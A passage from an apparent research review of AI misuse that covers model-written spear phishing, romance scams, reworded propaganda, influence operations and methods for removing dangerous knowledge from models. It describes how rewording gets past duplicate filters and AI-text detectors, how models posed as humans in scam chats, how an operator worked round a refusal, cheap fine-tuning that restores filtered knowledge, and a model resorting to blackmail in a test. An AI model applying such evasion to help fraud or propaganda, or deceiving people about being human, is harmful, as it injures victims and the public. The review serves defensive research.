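| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate, but among comparable people it raised clicks by about half. Most recipients of the generic emails had no public information online, and they seem to have been less likely to click on anything. About 300 employees who did have public information also received the generic email written by a model, and between 5.6 and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on how much information there was, for an average of just under 7%. The emails also differed in subject, as the generic one was a staff survey and the personalised ones were mostly about things like conferences and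 collaborations.

Personalisation helped more here than in political conversation, because knowing someone's field of research gives a stranger a believable reason to write to her, while knowing her age and party does not improve the evidence for a policy. But more information was not always better. Employees with the most public information clicked on only 6.3% of the personalised emails, while the other two groups clicked on more than 12%. The models tended to lose or blur details when they had a lot to summarise.

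Personalised emails written by a senior researcher in phishing and security did much better than the models' emails, drawing 24 clicks from the 99 that arrived. With so few emails, the true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 33%. But the researcher needed almost 12 hours to write a hundred emails, while the models' emails cost about three cents each. To match the researcher's 24 clicks, the models would have to write about 240 emails, at a cost of roughly $7. The models are therefore far cheaper for an attacker who doesn't mind which employee clicks, but on these figures the human expert is still the better choice for targeting one particular person.

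A smaller experiment found no gap between models and experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of participants clicked on fully automated personalised emails, the same share as for emails by human experts. The figure was 56% for automated emails made with some human help and 12% for a control group. The 101 participants were split into four groups of about 25, so each figure is uncertain by roughly 20 points either way, and the experiment could have missed a substantial gap. The university trial also used open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves and made little effort to optimise, so it may understate what the best models could do.

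Both experiments measured clicks rather than completed fraud, in which the victim gives up a password or money. In the university trial, employees had received a warning about phishing a week before, which would lower the click rate, but the security office also let the emails past the spam filter, which would raise it. Ethical limits make better evidence hard to get. For this reason, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoided sending model-written phishing emails to their intended targets and instead compared how suspicious such emails and real phishing emails seemed to people, which is even less direct evidence of who would fall for them.

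### Romance and recovery scams

Longer frauds depend on trust that builds over days or weeks. OpenAI divides them into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. The fake dating agency from Cambodia used models at each stage. Its social media advertisements targeted Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and led them to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent the men to a messaging app, where human workers and automated replies kept up the romance. A supposed mentor then pressed each man to complete a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment than the last. The scammers then invented a final fee, collected what they could and blocked him.

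The fake law firm scam targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as at least six law firms and as the FBI's internet crime centre, and offered to recover the losses. They promised to charge nothing until they succeeded, then asked for a 15% fee in advance. They used ChatGPT to translate their messages, sometimes in the style of a lawyer, and to make fake bar association membership cards. The FBI has warned the public about the scam. The scammers' messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars each, although OpenAI could not verify this.

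A model's persuasiveness doesn't explain all of this. The recovery scam also relied on the authority of lawyers and the FBI, and its victims badly wanted to believe it. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a major reason for interest in the dating agency. Suppose a scam reaches 100,000 people, 1% reply and 5% of those pay, which makes 50 victims. A more persuasive script that raised the share of repliers who pay to 7% would make 70. Cheap translation and automatic replies that let the scammers handle three times as many people would make 150, even if the messages were no more convincing.

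Gressel and colleagues give the best account of how scammers divide this work. They interviewed 145 people from inside romance-baiting operations, in which workers pose as romantic partners or friends and then steer victims into fake investments. Most were low-level workers, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted strangers and built trust, and senior specialists then took over to extract money.

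All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies. Their managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, so ChatGPT's popularity in these compounds is poor evidence that it was unusually persuasive or badly guarded.

The insiders knew of no scam that ran from start to finish without people. The main obstacle was cost, because coerced workers were still cheaper than API access to a model. Managers also considered the final stage too important to automate. The dating apps that Anthropic described in September 2026 divided the work differently and left the longer conversations to Claude. That business mostly needed to keep customers talking, so it had less reason to save the best human workers for a decisive moment.

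Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could handle the trust-building stage alone by having 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both were human, but one was a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that could recall earlier days and reply at a human pace. The volunteers trusted the automated partner more, and one called it "a very good listener". When each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app on the last day, 46% did so for the automated partner and 18% for the human.

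With 22 people, those percentages mean ten installations against four. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, and a productivity app may appeal to more people than a puzzle game. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers whose bosses would punish them for failing. The experiment therefore leaves open whether models are better than real scammers. It still shows that models from early 2025 could keep up a false identity for a week and use it to get a favour, which is most of what the junior workers in a compound have to do.

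The automated partner also relied on a different skill from the models in the political experiments, which persuaded people by presenting many facts. It succeeded through attention and patience, and the volunteers sent it 70 to 80% of all their messages. A company that trained its models to make fewer factual claims might make them less effective at propaganda without making them any worse at this kind of conversation. It could hardly train away their attentiveness, because customers want that too.

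Current safeguards did little to stop this use. Both models posed as people despite training meant to prevent it. Three widely used moderation filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations, which contained little besides friendly talk.

Truthfulness like GPT-5.2's would not help much either. A model can recognise a false conspiracy theory because the evidence is public, but it cannot check whether a man who wants "I miss you" translated into Indonesian is using his real name. A strict rule against posing as a human would be more useful. It could stop the automated receptionist, the invented people on the dating apps and the partner in the experiment, though it would also restrict some fiction and role play. It would not stop a worker in a compound who asks for a translation and sends it himself.

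## Producing new wording for every message

Translating "I miss you" for a romance scammer takes much less ability than carrying on the fake romance for a week, because the model only has to change the words and keep the meaning. The same ability lets a propagandist turn one talking point into fifty posts that each seem to come from a different person.

The wording varies because each token is chosen at random. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it draws one according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "The bus was" the probabilities are 50% for "late", 30% for "full" and 20% for "cancelled". Two runs would then pick the same word with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a message contained 20 independent choices like this one, two runs would produce the same message about once in 250 million attempts.

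A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the wording varies. The software raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 2 would change probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to about 42%, 32% and 26%. Real text varies less than this example suggests, because at many steps one word is almost certain and each word limits the ones after it. A user can also get more variety by asking for ten versions.

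### Matching words and matching meanings

Spam filters and social media companies often look for repetition. One way to detect copies is to split each text into overlapping three-word sequences, count the sequences that two texts share, and divide by the total number of distinct sequences across both. "The new bus timetable starts on Monday morning" has six such sequences, and "From Monday morning, buses run to a new timetable" has seven. They share none of the 13, so their similarity is zero, although they mean the same thing. If someone copies the first sentence but changes "Monday" to "Tuesday", the two versions share four of eight sequences and score 0.5, although they give different days.

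Lists of known scam phrases have the same weakness, as do lists of known malicious code, which GTG-20006 got around by rebuilding its malware. Rewording an email does not get it past a filter that checks its links or payment details. Readers also lose a clue, because clumsy phrasing used to give away many scams from abroad. In the romance scams that OpenAI described in February 2026, ChatGPT helped scammers write opening messages that might seem less obviously non-native.

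Software can instead compare meanings. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The two bus sentences would score close to 1, the maximum. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much rewording changes each kind of similarity. The researchers collected posts that many accounts had copied in two American disinformation campaigns, about the 2020 election and Covid-19, and used ChatGPT to reword them. The variety of vocabulary rose by 44%, while similarity of meaning fell by only about 7%.

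Matching posts by meaning therefore catches many reworded copies, but not all of them. Dash and colleagues had found the copied posts by linking those with a similarity of at least 0.9. A pair that scored 0.95 before rewording and lost 7% would score 0.88 and be missed. A company could lower the cutoff, but it would then link more posts by people who simply agree. A match in meaning is also weaker evidence of a common source than a match in wording. Forty accounts that post the same 30-word sentence almost certainly have a common source, but forty accounts that complain about a bus timetable in different words may belong to unconnected passengers.

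Detectors of AI-written text could not reliably tell the reworded posts from the copied ones. Dash and colleagues tested five detectors, whose average accuracy on the election posts ranged from 51% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. One correctly labelled 99% of the copied posts as human but only 5% of the reworded ones as AI.

Rewording had less effect on human readers. Dash and colleagues showed 1,200 people sets of ten posts. In two of the groups, seven of the ten posts repeated a campaign's message, copied in one group and reworded in the other. Both groups thought the posts were clearly trying to persuade them, with average ratings of 5.1 and 5.2 out of 6. Compared with a control group, people who saw copied posts were less willing to share one, and people who saw reworded posts thought that slightly more of the public agreed with the campaign. When Dash and colleagues compared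 the copied and reworded posts directly, they found no significant difference in belief, perceived agreement or willingness to share, although they treat the differences from the control group as advantages of rewording. The experiment is much better evidence that rewording gets past software than that it convinces people.

### How new the wording is

Models repeat themselves more than random sampling might suggest. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used a temperature of 1 and left out only the least likely words at each step. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers had an average similarity of meaning above 0.8. By comparison, answers to randomly chosen requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

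Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Even at a temperature of 2, with a filter to keep the text coherent, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8.

This sameness is not much of an obstacle for a propagandist, who wants fifty versions of one claim to mean the same thing. It is also unclear how much of it is specific to models, because the baseline was random pairs, not fifty people's answers to the same request. Some answers did share exact wording, though. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a line of advertising with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

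Shared phrases could help investigators connect posts that came from a model, but could also mislead them. If two unconnected shops can get nearly the same advertisement from chatbots, similar text is weaker evidence of coordination than it used to be.

Habits of style are also unreliable signs of misuse. OpenAI named one Chinese campaign "Nine—emdash line" partly for the em-dashes in its posts, but many honest writers use chatbots, and some use em-dashes without one. Operators also know about the habit. In two of the campaigns in OpenAI's February 2026 report, the published versions lacked the em-dashes in ChatGPT's text, and on a Ghanaian news site their removal left a garbled sentence. Some operators Anthropic investigated kept lists of banned words for their agents.

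Investigators learned more from evidence outside the text. A French advertising agency ran the fake news sites in Anthropic's cases, of which there were about 70. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. They also shared hosting, and most of the fake accounts that promoted them were created in June and July 2025. Better rewording would have disguised the articles, but it wouldn't have hidden the timing, the hosting or the accounts.

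### What one propaganda site gained

The best field evidence on rewording comes from DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it copied articles from partisan sites almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the two periods in *Generative propaganda*, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

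After the switch, searching for a snippet of an article no longer turned up the original. Wack and colleagues could still often find the source, because the rewritten version kept its facts, quotations and images and appeared on the same day.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain. They cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more staff.

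The measure of breadth was the entropy of each article's topics, which is zero if the article covers a single topic and rises as it mixes in more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is a slightly odd way to measure a site's breadth, because a site that published equal numbers of pure sports articles and pure war articles would score zero. The change in sources is more convincing. While the site copied articles, it needed outlets that already had the slant it wanted. Once it had a model, it could take a story from Fox News and add the slant, or translate one from Russian state media.

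The new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. Wack and colleagues took ten articles on the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 Americans. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The older, copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The model more than doubled the site's output without an obvious loss of quality.

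Most of that output, however, was background that made the site look like a real newspaper, which helped the operation pass off more than a dozen invented stories as news. One of them, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress. It is hard to judge how much the model helped the story spread, because nobody knows how many of those people looked at the rest of the site.

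### How far the campaigns reached

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 content stays in one community on one platform, Category 3 content reaches several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 content breaks into mainstream media. The table gives ratings where available.

| Operation | Reach | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
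| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Public response from a member of the European Parliament | 5 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts and local news outlets | 4 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Single-digit engagement on typical posts, but articles in regional news outlets | 4, low end | OpenAI, February 2026 |
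| Pro-Russian commentary for Africa | Few followers, but articles on African news sites | 4, low end | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| Posts for the Russian Rybar network | Over 150,000 views for one tweet | 3, top end | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | 3 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Videos on several channels, no sign of a wider audience | 3 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
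| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake accounts on several platforms | 3 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| French agency's fake news sites | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, little engagement | 2 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts, no sign of a real audience | 2 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Iranian opposition network | Its own media and accounts | 2 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
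| Kenyan political tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Russian state media | From about 2,000 views on Telegram to live broadcasts | – | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | – | OpenAI, October 2026 |
| Chinese police unit | Over 50,000 posts, fewer than 150 with more than 300 shares or comments | – | OpenAI, February 2026 |

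The ratings measure where content spread, not how many people read or believed it. The Argentine campaign is in Category 4 although hardly anyone reacted to its posts. The companies also shut down some operations before they found an audience, so the low ratings partly reflect early detection.

All four operations in Category 4 or above reached that level through news outlets, a radio station or other institutions. The one with the widest reach depended little on generated text. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, and its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior.

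NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a campaign whose operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who support Bandera. The operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, but a Peruvian outlet confirmed that at least one school event took place.

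### Whether text is what campaigns lack

Rewording is probably the most general of the abilities that appear in documented misuse. Carrying out a long intrusion takes a leading model, and persuasiveness in conversation depends heavily on post-training. For rewording, OpenAI's GPT-3 was good enough for DC Weekly, and GPT-3.5 was good enough for Dash and colleagues. Both models are now very old. Translation into a less common language or dialect probably needs a better model, so fewer models may be able to do it than can reword English.

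Rewording is also very hard to distinguish from legitimate work. The Kenyan operator had Claude write tweets in batches of 50 and used an identical template to advertise retail brands. OpenAI (2025) put requests such as translation in a grey zone because they can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The refusals that Anthropic reports mostly concerned more obvious harms. For instance, Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

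A general ability can still make little difference, though, and most propagandists seem to lack readers more than text. The clearest evidence is a batch of seven tweets that a Rybar operator generated from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The tweet on an account with 827 followers got 57 views, and the one on an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000. The tweets' different wording is unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

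An older campaign supports the same conclusion. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people around the 2016 American election, published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. The French agency used one Claude account to produce 8,913 articles, about nine weeks of the Russian agency's peak output, and reached almost nobody. KQED reported in 2024 that Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, thought AI increases volume and improves translation but does not solve the problem of distribution.

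Good text can sometimes help an operation reach more people, however. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that one of the outlets that published the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while the operation's social media comments attracted little attention. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and worked on the DC Weekly research, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more a few years ago. Editors judge writing, so fluent English helps with them in a way that it does not help an account with no followers.

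Fraud depends even less on having an audience, because a phishing email goes straight to its target. The sender only needs a message that gets past the spam filter and doesn't look suspicious, so rewording is probably more useful to fraudsters than to propagandists. How much more is uncertain, partly because the largest phishing trial, at the German university, bypassed the spam filter and so could not measure how many emails the filter would have blocked.

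## Whether a harmful ability can be removed while useful ones stay

A model that could not reword a message would be useless to a phisher, and to almost everyone else. The inseparability argument extends this point to every harmful ability:

- Harmful uses of a model draw on the same knowledge and skills as legitimate ones.
- Training cannot take away what the harmful uses need without also damaging the legitimate ones.
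- Any model capable enough to be useful is therefore capable enough to be misused.

The argument that a harmful ability can't be removed without losing useful ones works only if legitimate users need everything the harmful task requires. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus would need planning, ordinary laboratory skill and specialised knowledge of viruses. No developer could remove planning from a model and still sell it, but removing the specialised knowledge might be enough to stop that person, provided they could not get it elsewhere. Writing a phishing email requires nothing that legitimate users don't also need, so the argument could be right about fraud even if it is wrong about weapons.

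### Leaving material out of the training data

The most direct method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. A developer runs a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) over the data, deletes what it flags and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Comparing this model with an otherwise identical one trained on all the data shows the effect of the deletion.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had another model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology, and their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Much of the removed material was probably harmless, because a trained classifier cleared nearly half of the documents flagged in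 the final stage.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They deleted individual tokens as well as whole documents, since a harmless article may contain one revealing sentence.

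AISI's October 2026 study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues), applied data filtering directly to biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein model learns by predicting amino acids that have been hidden from it. Biologists can then use the model to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

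| Removed | Effect on that subject | Effect elsewhere | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology | No better than chance when the test scored each possible answer separately | No loss observed | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Information on weapons | From 33.7% to 30.8% on related questions, where guessing gives 25% | No significant loss | Chen and colleagues |
| Medicine | Near chance on two sets of medical exam questions | Slight loss in biology, none in other subjects | Rathi and Radford |
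| Viral proteins | Clearly worse predictions of mutation effects in the two largest models | Almost no change for other proteins | Maiwald and colleagues |

These results are evidence that training can separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge, but some of them are weaker than they look. Anthropic reports a 33% reduction because filtering lowered the model's score from 8.7 percentage points above random guessing to 5.8. The unfiltered model was not far above guessing, so the experiment is poor evidence about models that know a lot about weapons.

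The filter also affected predictions for viral proteins unevenly. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's loss of ability to predict hidden amino acids. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that predictions of mutation effects got worse. Predictions for the family that includes influenza barely changed. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so the filter may have had less ability to remove for other families.

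When filtering harms useful abilities, it harms those in neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford's models lost a little ability in biology when medical text was filtered out, and Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology. This fits the earlier theorem by Glukhov and colleagues, under which a vaccine researcher may lose a lot while a pastry chef loses nothing. More precise filters reduce the harm. At any given loss of medical ability, Rathi and Radford's models kept more of their ability in biology when the filter deleted tokens instead of documents.

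Filtering also became more effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they deleted whole documents instead, the filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/30 of the computing.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

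Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on material that was left out of its original training data. Maiwald and colleagues did this with the viral proteins they had removed. The largest model performed as well as its unfiltered counterpart after the equivalent of 12 to 20 hours on one H100, an advanced AI chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. No model needed more than 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the amount used in pre-training.

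Filtering a language model's training data does not make a harmful ability much more expensive to restore. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a training run of this length costs about $50.

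These prices don't include the work of finding suitable data or the skill needed to train a model. Most protein data is public, so finding it is a small obstacle. The skill needed may also be becoming less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help from language models among the ways people could remove such safeguards. It concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of open biological models but does not block it.

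The cost of restoring a protein model rose steeply with its size, from under 20 cents at 35 million parameters to $47 to $79 at 3 billion. If the cost rose only in proportion to size from there, restoring a model a thousand times larger would cost about $50,000 to $80,000. That would deter many individuals but not a government. This estimate is only a rough guide, because it is extrapolated a very long way from five small protein models.

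Training on permitted data can also restore part of the lost ability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, it closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models learned nothing about dangerous biology from training on encyclopedia articles, probably because viral proteins have a lot in common with other proteins and very little with encyclopedia articles. Filtering out what viral proteins share with other proteins would make the model worse for every biologist, so the inseparability argument is correct on this point.

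### Making a trained model forget

Filtering requires training a new model, which is expensive, while unlearning modifies a finished one. In an unlearning method called RMU, the developer trains the model on two sets of text, one about the unwanted subject and one about other things. On the first set, training pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern, so the later layers receive little usable information. On the second, it keeps the activity close to what it was before.

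An ability suppressed by unlearning can be easier to restore than one filtered out of the training data. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models treated with RMU, an unlearning method, initially predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did. But at 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens of further training to recover as the model trained on data with individual tokens removed. This suggests that RMU had mostly blocked the model's use of its medical knowledge rather than removing it.

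But the durability of filtering depends on how it is done. The model filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, a small advantage for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered by document and reported an advantage of more than ten times over other methods of this kind. They used larger models, a narrower subject and a very strict filter, any of which might explain the difference.

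One of the methods they compared, circuit breaking, also scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted subjects. The safeguard quickly stopped working when they trained the model on harmless encyclopedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore undo it by accident.

### Confining knowledge to a part that switches off

Filtering and unlearning take an ability away from everyone, including people who need it for legitimate work. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that avoids this. GRAM adds small modules to the layers of a network, one for each sensitive subject.

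When the model trains on a virology text, the main network and the virology module predict its words together. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the main network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so knowledge of virology builds up mostly in the module. On general text, training adjusts the main network, sometimes with a randomly chosen module switched on, so that the network learns to work with or without it. The company can later run the model with the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for the public.

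Roland and colleagues score each version by the fraction of its training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. In a small test on children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic with its module switched on and 0.61 on another topic with its module off. A model trained without that second topic scored 0.65 on it, so switching off the module worked about as well as filtering the training data. The last two scores are well above zero because writing a story about a deadline, for example, mostly requires general story-writing ability.

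They then trained a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. It kept and lost roughly the same abilities as the filtered models, but needed one training run instead of five. It also resisted relearning the removed subjects about as well as the filtered models when trained on them again. An unlearning method in the same comparison lost most of its effect after training on about half a million tokens.

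GRAM was also less affected by mistakes in sorting the data. When only half the training text had labels, filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to forget, while GRAM scored 0.60 (lower is better). A filter leaves unlabelled virology text in the training data, so the model learns from it. In GRAM, a module that has started to specialise in virology seems to absorb much of that unlabelled text.

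The experiments measured how well models predict text, which is only indirect evidence about misuse. A model might still find flaws in code with the cybersecurity module off, because that module learned from research papers and the main network learned programming. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also have not tested how post-training affects the modules.

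### Products with less cyber ability

When Anthropic released its commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training. Other scores rose. The Decoder reported an increase on a test of reasoning about documents, from 57.1% for Opus 4.6 to 80.6% for Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi described the new model's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6.

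Cyber scores stayed flat while general scores rose, as one would expect if the effort to reduce cyber ability had worked. But Anthropic's announcement includes no measure of the reduction, and without a comparison model trained in the normal way, it is hard to tell how much cyber ability would otherwise have risen.

Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, specifically on cyber tasks. The model was still better at them than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic thinks this probably came from general improvement. The gains were uneven. Quartz (2026) reported that in one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, almost the same as the 80% for Mythos 5, the company's stronger cyber model. But Opus 5 turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Weaker programming alone does not explain the gap, since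 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls the model the new state of the art on coding and knowledge work.

Finding a flaw is much like the careful reading a good programmer does when reviewing code, so it makes sense that this skill improved with general coding ability. Exploiting a flaw seems to need more specialised practice. This is the best available evidence that a company can hold back part of a dangerous skill in a leading general model, but it is not conclusive, because Mythos 5 may have other advantages that ordinary coding tests miss. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes only part of the gap to the missing training.

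### Whether dangerous scores follow general ability

Opus 5's cyber gains fit a wider pattern, since Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks found that most scores rise together. An earlier analysis of dozens of models, *Safetywashing* (2024), found that scores on many tests supposed to measure safety also closely followed general capability.

Such correlations do not prove that the abilities are inseparable. Most of these models learned from similar collections of internet text, which include virology among many other subjects. If two abilities improve together only because models learn both from the same data, changing the data should separate them. The protein models allow a direct test. The table shows how much the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations improved from the smallest model to the largest.

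| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| No viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

In the unfiltered models, general ability and ability on viral proteins grew together. Without viral proteins in the training data, general ability grew as before, but ability on viral proteins grew only 36% as much (interval 13 to 60%). Most of the link therefore came from the data, which developers can change. The rest came with general ability, so a large enough filtered model might do as well on viral proteins as a smaller unfiltered one.

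Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the exact percentage is uncertain. But Roland and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on everything else.

### Skills that no particular text teaches

All these removal experiments targeted subjects, such as medicine or virology. Planning, persuading and rewording are harder to remove because a filter has to identify the texts that teach an ability. A filter can identify a virology paper, but recipes, travel guides, software manuals and detective novels all contain plans, and a model can learn rewording from any two newspaper reports of the same football match. Deleting all such texts would leave a developer with little to train on.

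Research on unwanted habits suggests that removing something so widely spread would be difficult. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits of Google's Gemini models, including confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. Developers often post-train a model on answers written by another model, called the teacher. Deleting the answers that showed an unwanted trait frequently failed to remove it. For date confusion and blackmail, Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts where using a different teacher's answers removed the trait but deleting the prompts did not, so the trait must have come partly from the remaining examples. Because these are habits rather than abilities, the findings are only suggestive evidence about planning.

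Persuasion is a partial exception, because much of a model's persuasiveness comes from post-training. A company could leave out the training that increases it, as Anthropic did with exploits. But even the small open model that Hackenburg and colleagues used could change some people's minds before they tried to make it more persuasive. Telling a model to be truthful, which worked well against conspiracy theories, changes how the model uses this ability but doesn't remove it.

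Planning has no comparable exception, because it is what customers pay for. Long office tasks were among the areas where Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor. A company that held back planning to hinder intruders would lose those customers.

### Looking up what the model never learned

A model that can plan, search and read could look up the knowledge its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this objection with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models knew little about the subject but did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer.

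Adding circuit breaking helped because it made the models fail even when the text they were given contained the answer. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied that text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can give a model a search tool can also use it directly, so the model probably adds little. In AISI's study of virus protocols, people with only the internet did much worse than those with models, which is a reason to doubt this. But AISI did not test filtered models, so its result does not separate the help that came from information the models had learned in training from the help that came from their skill at finding and organising information. Comparing a filtered and an unfiltered model, both with search, would show how much protection filtering gives against someone who can look things up.

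If the information isn't public, a model can't find it by searching. The effects of filtering could then last longer, because an attacker would also lack the data needed to retrain the model. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some families of viruses from the training data mostly affected predictions for those families, and that models did not readily make up for the missing data by generalizing from other families. They see this as encouraging for proposals to control access to dangerous biological data.

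A company that keeps its model private can also use lookup to control who gets dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without that knowledge, then connecting it to a database that contains it only when a trusted user needs it. A vaccine researcher could then get full answers, while other users of the same model would have to find the information themselves.

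## How far safeguards differ between systems of similar ability

Most companies leave harmful abilities in their models and rely on refusals, filters and monitoring to prevent misuse. These safeguards might improve by themselves as models do, because a model that understands requests better should be harder to fool. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attempts to break companies' safeguards, Xander Davies recalls that people expected this when he entered the field. If they were right, equally able systems should be about equally hard to misuse.

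### Ability and resistance to attack

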